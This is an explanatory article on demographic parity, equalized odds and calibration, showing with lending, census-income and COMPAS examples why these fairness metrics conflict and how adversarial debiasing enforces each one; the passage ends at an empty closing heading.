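# Demographic parity versus equalized odds: how the choice of fairness metric changes adversarial debiasing and other bias mitigation methods

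## What do demographic parity and equalized odds require?

Demographic parity and equalized odds are two statistical definitions of fairness for predictive models. Banks, employers, hospitals and courts use such models to predict outcomes such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, and the results often differ between men and women or between racial groups. Demographic parity requires that every group receive positive decisions at the same rate, while equalized odds requires that every group have the same false positive and false negative rates. Researchers use both as *fairness metrics* and have built many *bias mitigation* methods that push a model towards one or the other. The best known, adversarial debiasing, trains the model against a second model that predicts each person's group. Someone has to choose the metric first, because a useful model generally cannot satisfy both when the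 predicted outcome is more common in some groups than in others.

### A lending example

Suppose a bank trains a model on past loans to predict whether an applicant will repay. The *label*, Y, is the recorded outcome, with Y = 1 if the person repaid and Y = 0 if the person defaulted. The *prediction*, Ŷ, is the model's output, and Ŷ = 1 means the bank approves the loan. The *protected attribute*, A, is the characteristic, such as sex or race, that defines the groups the bank compares to measure fairness. To test the model, the bank runs it on 200 past borrowers whose outcomes it knows, 100 from each of two groups.

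| | Group A = 0 | Group A = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid, model approves | 28 | 48 |
| Repaid, model refuses | 12 | 12 |
| Defaulted, model approves | 6 | 10 |
| Defaulted, model refuses | 54 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

Four rates summarize these counts.

| Rate | Meaning | A = 0 | A = 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | share of the group with a positive label | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
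| Selection rate | share of the group with a positive prediction | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| True positive rate | share of repayers whom the model approves | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| False positive rate | share of defaulters whom the model approves | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The base rate is a property of the borrowers, so it would be the same under any model, while the other three rates depend on how the model classifies those borrowers.

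### The definitions and their gaps

Demographic parity holds when Ŷ is independent of A, so that knowing a person's group tells you nothing about the decision. With two groups and a yes-or-no decision this becomes

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

The *demographic parity gap* is the difference between the two sides, here 0.58 − 0.34 = 0.24. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), a survey, lists statistical parity, independence, equal acceptance rate, benchmarking and group fairness as other names for demographic parity.

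Equalized odds holds when Ŷ is independent of A *given Y*. The name comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, who wrote the binary case as

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1.

Equalized odds requires groups to have equal true positive rates (y = 1) and equal false positive rates (y = 0). The prediction may still vary with the group, but only because the label does. For example, a group that repays more often may receive more loans.

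That leaves two differences to report, 0.10 and 0.15, which papers combine in different ways. The *equalized odds gap* is 0.25 if you add them, 0.125 if you average them and 0.15 if you take the larger, so a published figure means little without its formula. A combined figure also doesn't show which group each difference favours. In the example, both differences favour group A = 1, whose repayers and defaulters are both more likely to get a loan than those in the other group.

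*Equal opportunity* is a weaker condition that applies the same equation to only one label value. Hardt and colleagues chose the favourable value, Y = 1, so people who would repay must have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. The condition doesn't constrain decisions about those who would default. The bank's gap by this measure is 0.10. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) defines equal opportunity for any chosen label value, which helps when a positive label is unfavourable, as in predicting reoffending.

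All three definitions apply to numerical scores as well as yes-or-no decisions, and to more than two groups. Hardt and colleagues note that if a score satisfies equalized odds, so does every decision made by applying a fixed threshold to that score.

### What each metric needs as input

The bank needed only the approval totals, 34 and 58, to compute the demographic parity gap, so it could also compute the gap for last week's applicants. The equalized odds gap requires sorting people into repayers and defaulters first, so the bank needs a label for every person tested. A lender gets those labels months or years after making the loans, and never gets them for the people it turned away.

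The labels also have to be accurate. Hardt and colleagues warn that the measured outcome may be unreliable or biased. Arrest records are the usual example. If police patrol poor neighbourhoods more heavily, rearrest is a skewed measure of reoffending. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) therefore see demographic parity as most relevant where reliable outcome data are hard to get and a positive decision is desirable, as in employment, credit and criminal justice. They favour equal opportunity for settings like healthcare, where diagnoses are reasonably accurate and a missed diagnosis does harm.

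Both metrics require data on the protected attribute A, which can be hard to get. Lenders rarely observe race directly and usually estimate it, often from surnames and addresses, according to *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026). Such estimates can bias the measured disparity and make it less certain.

Neither metric uses any information beyond Y, Ŷ and A, which limits what either can establish. Hardt and colleagues showed this with two constructed situations. In one, the most accurate score combines a relevant feature, such as driving record, with a feature that only marks the group, such as the language spoken at home. In the other, the most accurate score uses only income, which directly affects repayment and differs between groups. Many people would object to the language-based score and accept the income-based one. Yet label, group and score can have the same joint distribution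 in both situations, so no test based only on those three quantities can distinguish them. Hardt and colleagues therefore offer equalized odds as a way to find problems that deserve a closer look, and they don't treat passing it as proof of fairness.

### Where the ideas came from

Both metrics were in print decades before machine-learning researchers took up fairness. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace them to researchers who studied school and employment tests after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. In 1971 Darlington listed four candidate criteria for a fair test. One was zero correlation between test score and group, which is essentially demographic parity. Another was zero correlation between score and group after controlling for the true outcome, which is close to equalized odds. Nancy Cole proposed equal true positive rates in 1973. In 1976 Petersen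 and Novick considered equal true positive and true negative rates together, which amounts to equalized odds because the false positive rate is one minus the true negative rate. Several of these researchers explored the criteria without recommending any. The field could not agree on when to use each criterion, and the work had largely stopped by the end of the 1970s.

Computer scientists returned to the subject around 2011. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) examined demographic parity, which they called statistical parity. They saw an advantage in it, because when it holds, the decision a person received gives no information about that person's group. They still judged it inadequate because it doesn't constrain who within a group is selected. For example, they describe firms that are audited on how many minority candidates they interview. Some invite enough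 of these candidates but take less care to invite the strongest. Parity then holds at the interview stage, but the candidates' poor results can later serve as an excuse for not hiring from that group.

The same thing can happen at the bank. If it approves 50 certain repayers from group A = 1 and 50 randomly chosen applicants from group A = 0, the demographic parity gap is zero. But the random draw will include about 20 repayers and 30 defaulters, many of whom will end up with a damaged credit record. Hardt and colleagues add that this can happen without malice, since a model with little training data on one group will select badly from that group by default. These approvals violate equalized odds, because the true positive rate is 0.83 for group A = 1 and about 0.50 for group A = 0, while the false positive rates are zero and about 0.50. I think the objection shows that parity is insufficient,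 not that it is harmful, because a careful bank could also satisfy parity by approving the 50 most promising applicants in each group.

Hardt and colleagues also described a second objection, that demographic parity rules out a perfect predictor whenever base rates differ. Such a predictor would approve 40 people in group A = 0 and 60 in group A = 1, a gap of 0.20. To close the gap, the bank would have to refuse people who would repay or lend to people who would not. Equalized odds permits the perfect predictor, which has a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0 in both groups. The strength of this objection depends on the label. If Y records what people really did, predicting it perfectly is hard to call discriminatory. But if Y reflects past unfairness, a perfect predictor reproduces that unfairness and still satisfies equalized odds. *Machine learning fairness notions*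 therefore calls parity misleading where base rates differ and suitable where the label is untrustworthy.

### Why deleting the protected attribute is not enough

An alternative to both metrics, *fairness through unawareness*, withholds A from the model. It fails because other features reveal the group. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a bank whose training data omit skin colour but include postal codes. Because people from one postal code often defaulted, the system gives everyone who lives there a lower rating. If most of those residents share a skin colour, omitting it from the data has achieved little. Features that stand in for a protected attribute are called *proxies*.

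Researchers often test mitigation methods on the UCI Adult data, which show how strong proxies can be. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996) contains 48,842 records from the 1994 US census, each with 14 features, including age, education, occupation, marital status, race and sex. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The dataset's notes, the *uci census codebook*, list 32,561 training records and 16,281 test records, and report that about 24 percent of people in the data are high earners. Ceccon and colleagues give base rates of 31 percent for men and 11 percent for women.

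They trained models on these data without the sex column. The remaining columns include "relationship", whose values include Husband and Wife. A separate model trained to predict sex from the remaining columns reached an AUC of 0.93. (AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random man as more likely male than a random woman; guessing gives 0.5.) Their income model, a logistic regression, still had a demographic parity gap of 0.18, close to the 0.20 gap in the labels. It correctly identified 61 percent of the high-earning men and 53 percent of the high-earning women.

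Deleting the proxies as well can help. When Ceccon and colleagues treated marital status as the protected attribute and dropped the column most correlated with it from the Adult dataset, both the demographic parity and equal opportunity gaps shrank sharply. On a second census dataset with weaker proxies, the same step changed almost nothing. Deleting proxies also discards information, and many proxies are useful for prediction. Sharma gives the example of credit history length, which is correlated with age but also helps predict repayment.

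Removing A can even make demographic parity harder to achieve. Zhang and colleagues generated artificial data in which each person belongs to group 0 or group 1 and has a hidden quality that averages one point higher in group 1. The model's inputs are the group, r, and a noisy measurement of the quality, u. A second noisy measurement determines the label. In an ordinary logistic regression, u and r both had weights of about 0.7. Dropping r would leave u, which still averages a point higher in group 1. When they trained the model for demographic parity instead, it learned roughly 0.6u − 0.6r plus a constant. The difference u − r is pure noise around the same average in both groups, so it is independent of the group, but the model needs r to compute it.

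### Where a method can intervene

A mitigation method can act at three points. *Pre-processing* changes the training data, for example by giving some records more weight than others. *In-processing* changes the training procedure by adding a fairness constraint or an adversary. *Post-processing* adjusts the trained model's outputs without changing the model, for example by setting a different approval threshold for each group.

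## Why can a model be fair by one metric and unfair by the other?

The bank's model fails both metrics, and closing one gap generally doesn't close the other. When base rates differ, a model with equal error rates across groups must select the groups at different rates unless its predictions carry no information. Equal selection rates don't guarantee equal error rates either, as the bank's random approvals in group A = 0 showed.

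### How base rates link the two metrics

A group's positive predictions go partly to people with positive labels and partly to people with negative ones. Write p for the group's base rate, TPR for its true positive rate and FPR for its false positive rate. Then

selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p.

For the bank's group A = 0 this gives 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.34, and for group A = 1 it gives 0.25 + 0.55 × 0.60 = 0.58, as in the table of rates. The difference TPR − FPR measures how well the model distinguishes repayers from defaulters. It is 1 for a perfect predictor and 0 for a model that approves repayers and defaulters at the same rate.

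Now suppose equalized odds holds exactly, so that both groups have the same TPR and the same FPR. Subtracting one group's selection rate from the other's leaves

demographic parity gap = (TPR − FPR) × (difference in base rates).

When both groups have the same TPR and FPR, the parity gap equals TPR minus FPR, multiplied by the difference in base rates. Both metrics can therefore hold only if the base rates match or the predictor is uninformative (TPR = FPR). If the bank brought both groups to a TPR of 0.75 and an FPR of 0.15, its parity gap would fall from 0.24 to 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12. The bank could shrink the gap further while keeping error rates equal only by making the model less informative. A more informative model would have a larger gap, up to 0.20 for a perfect predictor.

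The two metrics also conflict for numerical scores. If base rates differ and a score has the same distribution in both groups, overall and within each label value, then the score is independent of the label. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) credits this result to Barocas and colleagues, and Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove it again in *The Pokémon Theorem* by the same kind of subtraction.

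### The conflict as a picture

Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, reach this result by algebra and then draw it. They put FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical axis, so that each group's error rates become a point. Fixing a group's selection rate at q and rearranging the formula above gives

TPR = q/p − ((1 − p)/p) × FPR,

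which is a straight line sloping downwards. Along it, a group keeps the same selection rate while false positives replace true positives. The slope depends only on the base rate. In their example a bank preselects mortgage applicants, and the base rate is one third among experienced workers and 0.1 among young workers. The slopes are then −2 and −9.

Demographic parity requires both groups to have the same selection rate q, which restricts each group to a line of possible FPR and TPR values. Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, with equal FPRs and equal TPRs. If the groups have different base rates, their lines have different slopes and cross only where FPR and TPR both equal q. At that point, the model selects people at the same rate whether their true label is positive or negative. If the base rates are equal, the lines coincide, and the model satisfies both metrics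 whenever both groups share a point on that line.

Bargh and colleagues illustrate this with four settings for the mortgage model. Each cell gives the value for experienced workers first, then for young workers.

| Setting | FPR | TPR | Selection rate | Metrics satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.30 | both |
| B | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.43, 0.34 | equalized odds |
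| C | 0.10, 0.26 | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.30, 0.30 | demographic parity |
| D | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.45, 0.80 | 0.35, 0.35 | demographic parity |

In setting A, the bank selects 30 percent of everyone at random. Setting C also satisfies equal opportunity, since the true positive rates match, so demographic parity is compatible with that weaker condition even when the model is informative. The false positive rates must then differ between the groups. Of the workers the bank selects in setting C, 460 of the 600 young workers would fail to repay on time, compared with 400 of the 1,800 experienced workers.

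### Equalized odds without parity: the Adult data

The same pattern appears in an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who trained an income model on the Adult data twice, once normally and once with an adversary that enforces equalized odds. They note in a footnote that demographic parity and equalized odds are "generally incongruent". The selection rates can be calculated from their published test counts for 5,421 women and 10,860 men.

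| | Women, ordinary | Women, debiased | Men, ordinary | Men, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.025 | 0.065 | 0.092 | 0.070 |
| False negative rate | 0.449 | 0.446 | 0.367 | 0.435 |
| Predicted high earners | 445 | 640 | 2,759 | 2,373 |
| Selection rate | 8.2% | 11.8% | 25.4% | 21.9% |

The training worked by the standard of equalized odds. Men and women had nearly equal false positive and false negative rates, and neither remaining difference was statistically significant (p = 0.25 and p = 0.62, respectively). Overall accuracy fell only from 86.0 to 84.5 percent. The debiased model still clearly fails demographic parity, because it selects women at 0.54 times the rate of men. The training did improve that ratio, which was 0.32 before.

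To see where it stopped, extend the identity to groups with unequal error rates. With subscript 1 for men and 0 for women,

parity gap = (p₁ − p₀) × (TPR₀ − FPR₀) + p₁ × (TPR₁ − TPR₀) + (1 − p₁) × (FPR₁ − FPR₀).

The term containing p₁ − p₀ comes from the base rates, and the other terms come from unequal errors. Base rates in the test data are 10.9 percent for women and 30.0 percent for men. The gap in the ordinary model was 17.2 percentage points, with 10.0 from base rates and 7.2 from unequal errors. The gap in the debiased model was 10.0 points, with 9.3 from base rates and 0.7 from unequal errors. The training removed about nine tenths of the part from unequal errors, which equalized odds covers, but barely changed the part from base rates.

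The error rates became level mainly because the model wrongly predicted high earnings for more women and missed more high-earning men. Among women, false positive predictions rose from 120 to 313, while correct ones rose only from 325 to 327, so women who were high earners gained almost nothing. Among men, correct positive predictions fell from 2,062 to 1,840. Equalized odds permits this because it constrains only the differences in error rates between groups.

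### Parity without equalized odds

The reverse can happen even when the groups have the same base rate. Suppose the bank tests another model on 100 borrowers from each of two groups, and half of each group repaid.

| | Group A = 0 | Group A = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| False positive rate | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Repayers approved | 35 | 30 |
| Defaulters approved | 5 | 10 |
| Selection rate | 0.4 | 0.4 |

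The demographic parity gap is zero, but the model serves group A = 1 worse. It refuses a larger share of the people who would repay and lends to a larger share of those who would default. In the extended identity, the base-rate term is zero and the error terms cancel: 0.5 × (−0.1) + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0. Because the base rates are equal, the bank could have satisfied both metrics, but checking only selection rates would not reveal the difference in error rates.

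This matters most when an auditor has no labels. Bargh and colleagues cite Dutch studies that compare each group's share of the people selected with its share of the population. One such study examined checks on whether students were entitled to their grants. Bargh and colleagues prove that this comparison is equivalent to demographic parity, so it can't show whether error rates are equal. Groups selected in proportion to their population may still have different error rates, and a model with equal error rates would select them out of proportion if base rates differed. They sensibly advise analysts to estimate the base rates before interpreting a parity result, but without labels the estimate has to come from another source, which may have its own biases.

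### How closely can both hold at once?

Few organisations need exact equality, but allowing a small gap still restricts the model. The base rates in the Adult dataset differ by 0.191. If equalized odds holds exactly and the parity gap may be at most 5 percentage points, TPR − FPR can be at most 0.05 / 0.191, or about 0.26. Zhang and colleagues' debiased model has a value of about 0.49, so meeting the limit would reduce its ability to distinguish positives from negatives by nearly half on this measure.

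Matsui Smola and Smola describe a crude way to reduce the parity gap while keeping error rates similar across groups: keep the model's decision for a random share of people and give everyone else the same fixed answer. If the Adult model kept its predictions for a random half and predicted a low income for the others, the parity gap would fall from 10.0 to 5.0 points and the error rates would stay nearly equal for men and women. But the model would still select women at 0.54 times the rate of men, because both selection rates would halve. A small gap in percentage points can therefore result from the model selecting few people.

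They also derive a limit on accuracy. For a decision that satisfies equalized odds exactly, the share of wrong predictions is at least

min(p, 1 − p) × (1 − parity gap / difference in base rates),

where p is now the base rate of the whole population. In the Adult test data p is 0.236. A parity gap of 5 points therefore caps accuracy at about 82.6 percent, and a gap of zero caps it at 76.4 percent, which a model could reach by predicting that nobody is a high earner.

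A limit on the ratio of selection rates works differently. The four-fifths rule, a US guideline, flags a group whose selection rate is below 80 percent of the highest group's. On the Adult base rates, with exact equalized odds, passing it requires

FPR + 0.109 × (TPR − FPR) ≥ 0.8 × [FPR + 0.300 × (TPR − FPR)],

which simplifies to TPR − FPR ≤ 1.53 × FPR. The more false positives the model makes, the more informative it may be. At a false positive rate of 0.07, close to that of the debiased model, TPR − FPR can be at most 0.11. The model could then find only about 18 percent of high earners, compared with about 56 percent now. To keep TPR − FPR at 0.49 it would need a false positive rate of at least 0.32. Accuracy would drop to about 71 percent, which is worse than predicting a low income for everyone.

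The picture is less bleak if equalized odds has a tolerance too. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that, in each group,

|TPR − FPR| ≤ (parity gap + error-rate gap) / difference in base rates,

where the error-rate gap is the larger of the differences in TPR and FPR. Allowing 5 points for each raises the ceiling on Adult from 0.26 to 0.10 / 0.191, or about 0.52, slightly above what Zhang and colleagues' model achieved. Ordinary models are capable of that much. In Matsui Smola and Smola's own tests on Adult, the best threshold rules reached 0.63 in one group and 0.73 in the other.

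To reach the ceiling, the group with the lower base rate must have higher true and false positive rates. Here women's rates would each have to be 5 points higher than men's, which would offset part of the gap that base rates create. If men's rates were 5 points higher instead, the gap would widen. Bargh and colleagues conclude that a team that needs to satisfy both metrics must select at random. This is correct if both must be satisfied exactly, but it overstates the problem for a team that can accept a difference of a few points on each.

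### Calibration as a third demand

Demographic parity and equalized odds can also conflict with *calibration*. A risk score is calibrated within groups if, for example, about 70 percent of the people with a score of 0.7 in each group have a positive label. The related condition for yes-or-no predictions is *predictive parity*, which requires positive predictions to be correct equally often in each group. The best-known dispute over these metrics concerns COMPAS, Northpointe's tool for scoring US defendants' risk of reoffending, where a positive prediction counts against the defendant. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compares scores from Broward County, Florida, with defendants' records over the next two years. Among people who did not reoffend, the tool rated 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among people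 who did reoffend, it rated 28 percent of Black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants as low risk. Northpointe answered that the tool satisfied predictive parity, and ProPublica's own counts roughly support this. Of the defendants rated higher risk, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants reoffended. ProPublica replied that a tool can serve judges well and still look very different to the defendants it wrongly classifies. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later identified a data-processing error that had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The error also affects the predictive parity figures but barely changes the error rates.

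Both sides could be right about their own metric. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, writes PPV for the share of positive predictions that are correct and shows that

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

If PPV is the same in both groups but the base rate p differs, FPR and TPR cannot both be equal unless the model has no true positives or no false positives. In the COMPAS data, base rates were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. With equal PPV, the ratio of FPR to TPR must be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves the corresponding result for scores. Scores can be calibrated within each group and have equal averages across groups, both among people with positive labels and among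 people with negative labels, only if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. A version of the theorem also covers approximate fairness.

Zhang and colleagues' counts for the Adult dataset show the same trade-off. In the ordinary model, 73 percent of the women and 75 percent of the men predicted to be high earners were high earners. After training for equalized odds, the figures were 51 and 78 percent. Equalizing the error rates made a positive prediction much less reliable for women than for men.

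Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, fit all three demands into one equation:

P(Y | Ŷ, A) × P(Ŷ | A) = P(Ŷ | Y, A) × P(Y | A).

The factors, from left to right, concern predictive parity, demographic parity, equalized odds and the base rate. For yes-or-no decisions, demographic parity and predictive parity can both hold only if the groups' true positive rates are inversely proportional to their base rates. On Adult, the model would have to identify high-earning men at about 0.36 times the rate at which it identifies high-earning women. A calibrated score cannot satisfy demographic parity when base rates differ, because its average in each group equals that group's base rate.

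Some of the conflict disappears if a system applies the demands at different stages. According to *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026), Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar showed in 2021 that a calibrated score can, under certain conditions, feed decisions with equal error rates. Better prediction also helps. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, consider scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole. They prove that miscalibration within groups plus the imbalance in scores between people with the same label, suitably weighted, equals

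mean squared error × [P(A = 1 | Y = 1) − P(A = 1 | Y = 0)].

A more accurate score therefore has less total unfairness of these kinds. Under exact equalized odds, however, a more informative model has a larger demographic parity gap. Violations in opposite directions can cancel in this total unfairness. When Elzayn and Goldin applied standard mitigation methods to the COMPAS data, the methods that reduced one violation tended to increase another, and the total grew as accuracy fell.

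## What must an adversary see to enforce each metric?

Adversarial debiasing trains two models together. The *predictor* estimates the label from a person's features, and the *adversary* estimates the protected attribute from the predictor's output. Training pushes the predictor to estimate the label accurately while making its output useless to the adversary. Zhang and colleagues also gave their adversary the true label, which directs the training towards equalized odds. As a result, their debiased income model had nearly equal error rates for men and women but unequal selection rates. If the adversary had received only the prediction, the same procedure would have aimed for demographic parity.

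### The input for each metric

Demographic parity requires Ŷ to be independent of A, so the adversary receives only Ŷ. If it can predict A better than it could from the group sizes alone, Ŷ and A are dependent. The bank's original model fails this test. It approved 92 of the 200 borrowers, 58 of them from group A = 1, and refused 108, 66 of them from group A = 0. An adversary that guesses A = 1 for every approval and A = 0 for every refusal is right 124 times, compared with about 100 for guessing without seeing Ŷ.

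For equalized odds, the adversary receives both Ŷ and Y. When base rates differ, Y alone gives the adversary some information about the group. In the bank example, 60 of the 100 repayers belong to group A = 1. The predictor can't change what the adversary learns from Y, only what Ŷ adds. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (2017) explains informally that Y may reveal something about A, but Ŷ must reveal nothing more once Y is known.

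For equal opportunity, the adversary again receives only Ŷ, but it trains only on people with the chosen label value. The bank would train it only on people who repaid. Everyone in that set has the same label, so base rates no longer matter.

A team can also enforce equalized odds with a separate adversary for each label value, each with its own penalty weight. *A Fair Pricing Model via Adversarial Learning* (2022), which deals with insurance premiums, describes this design. The weights let an insurer penalize differences in false positive rates more heavily than differences in false negative rates, or the reverse.

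All of these designs use the adversary only during training. The bank needs group memberships and labels for its past borrowers, but the finished predictor needs no label for a new applicant. It may still use A as an input, which Zhang and colleagues usually allow.

### Why the adversary reads a score

A loan decision is a yes or a no, but the adversary receives the score behind it, such as an estimated repayment probability of 0.62. When the predictor is a neural network or similar model, each step of training calculates how a tiny change in each of its weights would affect the adversary's loss. A tiny change moves the score slightly but almost never flips the decision. If the adversary received decisions instead, the calculated effect would be zero nearly everywhere, and the predictor couldn't learn from the adversary.

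Using the score also makes the requirement stricter. Pfohl, Coulet and colleagues (2018), in *Creating Fair Models of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk*, trained an equalized odds adversary on the health records of 250,509 patients. The adversary received the true outcome and the predictor's *logit*, the score before it is converted to a probability. Because a score that satisfies equalized odds does so at every threshold, doctors could later change the threshold for prescribing a drug without violating equalized odds.

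Their results show that closely matched score distributions can still leave differences at a particular threshold. The adversary for race brought the six groups' distributions much closer together, reducing the average distance between groups from 0.0091 to 0.0011 among patients who had no heart attack or stroke. At the 7.5 percent risk threshold, the relative spread of false negative rates (standard deviation divided by mean) fell from 0.27 to 0.04, but the spread of false positive rates rose from 0.45 to 0.56. Only 1.35 percent of the patients had an event, so the threshold lies in the tail of the scores, where a small absolute difference can be a large relative one. A team with a fixed threshold should therefore check the error rates at that threshold.

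Conversely, decisions can look fair after thresholding even when the underlying scores still depend on the protected attribute. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (Xu, 2026) compared several methods for predicting whether a person is smiling in CelebA, a set of face photographs. Several looked about equally fair after thresholding, although their scores still depended on sex among people with the same label. Using those scores for ranking, or with a new threshold, could bring the disparity back.

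### The predictor's update

Write L_pred for the predictor's loss on the label and L_adv for the adversary's loss on the protected attribute. The adversary adjusts its own weights to reduce L_adv in the usual way. The predictor's weights W affect both losses. Let g be the gradient of L_pred with respect to W, and h the gradient of L_adv with respect to W. A gradient points in the direction in which a loss rises fastest, so ordinary training moves W in the direction −g. Zhang and colleagues instead move W against

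g − proj_h(g) − αh.

The term g is the task gradient, and moving against it improves the predictions. The projection proj_h(g) is the part of g that lies along h. Subtracting it leaves a step that improves predictions without changing the adversary's loss, at least for small steps. The last term moves W in the direction that raises the adversary's loss, and α sets how strongly.

An example with two weights shows why the projection matters. Suppose the predictor's loss has gradient g = (3, 4), the adversary's loss has gradient h = (2, 0), and α = 1. Ordinary training moves the weights in the direction −g = (−3, −4). The adversary's loss changes in proportion to the dot product of this step with h, which is −6, so it falls. Subtracting αh from g without the projection gives the step (−1, −4), whose product with h is −2, so the adversary's loss still falls. With the projection, proj_h(g) = (3,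 0) and the step becomes (2, −4). Its product with h is 4, so the adversary's loss rises, and its product with g is −10, so the predictor's loss still falls.

With the projection in place, the adversary's loss rises at a rate of α times the squared length of h, whatever the task gradient is. This is because the projection removes the task gradient's whole component along h, even when that component would have raised the adversary's loss.

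The following pseudocode gives the full procedure. Only the line that sets `view` depends on the metric.

```
for each training step:
    draw a batch of examples (x, y, a)
    score = predictor(x; W)            # continuous output

    view = score                       # demographic parity
        or (score, y)                  # equalized odds
        or score where y = 1           # equal opportunity

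    L_pred = loss(score, y)
    L_adv  = loss(adversary(view; U), a)

    g = gradient of L_pred with respect to W
    h = gradient of L_adv with respect to W

    U = U - step_U * (gradient of L_adv with respect to U)
    W = W - step_W * (g - projection of g onto h - alpha * h)
```

For equal opportunity, the restriction to y = 1 applies only to the adversary, and the predictor still learns from every example.

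### The stopping point

The adversary's accuracy is a poor guide to whether training has succeeded, because the accuracy it should reach against a fair predictor depends on the metric. Zhang and colleagues instead use the adversary's *cross-entropy loss*, which is the average of −log₂ of the probability the adversary gave to each person's true group, measured in bits. With two groups of equal size, an adversary that always answers "50 percent" has a loss of exactly 1 bit.

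The lowest loss an adversary can reach without any information is the entropy of the group, H(A). Given the label Y, it can reach the conditional entropy H(A|Y), which is lower when base rates differ. Demographic parity holds if the best possible adversary given the prediction Ŷ still has a loss of H(A). Equalized odds holds if the best possible adversary given both Ŷ and Y still has a loss of H(A|Y). For either metric, any drop below that loss is the information that the prediction leaks about the group. For equalized odds, this leak is the *conditional mutual information* I(Ŷ; A|Y), which Xu proves is zero exactly when equalized odds holds.

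For the bank's original model, the losses in bits are as follows.

| Target | Adversary receives | Best loss without Ŷ | Best loss with Ŷ | Leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Ŷ | 1.000 | 0.958 | 0.042 |
| Equalized odds | Ŷ and Y | 0.971 | 0.952 | 0.019 |
| Equal opportunity | Ŷ, repayers only | 0.971 | 0.962 | 0.009 |

The best adversaries for demographic parity and equalized odds each predict the group correctly for 124 of the 200 people. But the equalized odds adversary also receives the label Y, and could get 120 right from Y alone by predicting A = 1 for repayers and A = 0 for defaulters. It would still be right 60 percent of the time if the bank retrained its model until equalized odds held exactly. Increasing α to bring that accuracy down to 50 percent would damage the predictor and still fail, since no predictor can remove information that comes from Y.

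Counting correct guesses has a different problem for the equal opportunity adversary, which guesses the group correctly for 60 of the 100 repayers with or without Ŷ, although the true positive rates differ by 10 points. Ŷ changes how confident the adversary should be but not which group is the better guess, so the adversary's loss falls while its accuracy stays the same.

### What the theory guarantees

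Zhang and colleagues prove three propositions about the method. The first is that if both models converge, the adversary gains no advantage from the prediction. The other two assume that A is discrete and that the adversary is the best possible one for its inputs. If the adversary receives only Ŷ and its loss equals the entropy H(A), demographic parity holds. If it receives Ŷ and Y and its loss can't get below H(A|Y), equalized odds holds. This is because the best adversary's loss is H(A|Ŷ) in the first case and H(A|Ŷ, Y) in the second, and these would be lower than H(A) and H(A|Y), respectively, if Ŷ carried any additional information about A.

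The first proposition is the weak point because it assumes that the adversary's loss is convex in the adversary's weights and concave in the predictor's weights. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that most uses of neural networks don't satisfy this assumption. It also fails in much simpler cases. If the predictor produces a linear score and the adversary is a logistic regression on that score, the adversary's loss is convex in the predictor's weights rather than concave. The proposition also assumes convergence, which is hard to achieve in practice.

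The other two propositions hold without convexity, but they require the best possible adversary. A weak adversary can have a loss of H(A|Y) either because the prediction leaks nothing or because the adversary can't use what leaks. Zhang and colleagues note that a restricted adversary enforces only a restricted kind of independence. For example, a linear adversary removes only linear relationships.

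This matters most when the protected attribute is continuous, such as age. *A Fair Pricing Model via Adversarial Learning* shows a limit of Zhang and colleagues' method, which they present as working unchanged for continuous attributes. An adversary trained to minimize squared error learns the average of A for each prediction, so it can't detect any dependence that remains once those averages are equal. Suppose a lender approves everyone aged 45 and refuses everyone aged 25 or 65, and there are as many applicants aged 25 as 65. The average age is 45 among both the approved and the refused, so the adversary detects no dependence even though age fully determines the decision.

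In their example with a continuous attribute, Zhang and colleagues trained a predictor to complete analogies using word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. A linear adversary received only the predicted word's embedding, as for demographic parity, and estimated how far the correct answer lay along a "gender direction" computed from pairs such as *he* and *she*. The closest completions for "he is to she as doctor is to" were *nurse*, *nanny* and *fiancée* before debiasing, and *nurse*, *obstetrician* and *pediatrician* afterwards. *Nurse* stayed first because it is the nearest neighbour of *doctor* in those embeddings.

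### Why the form of the label input matters

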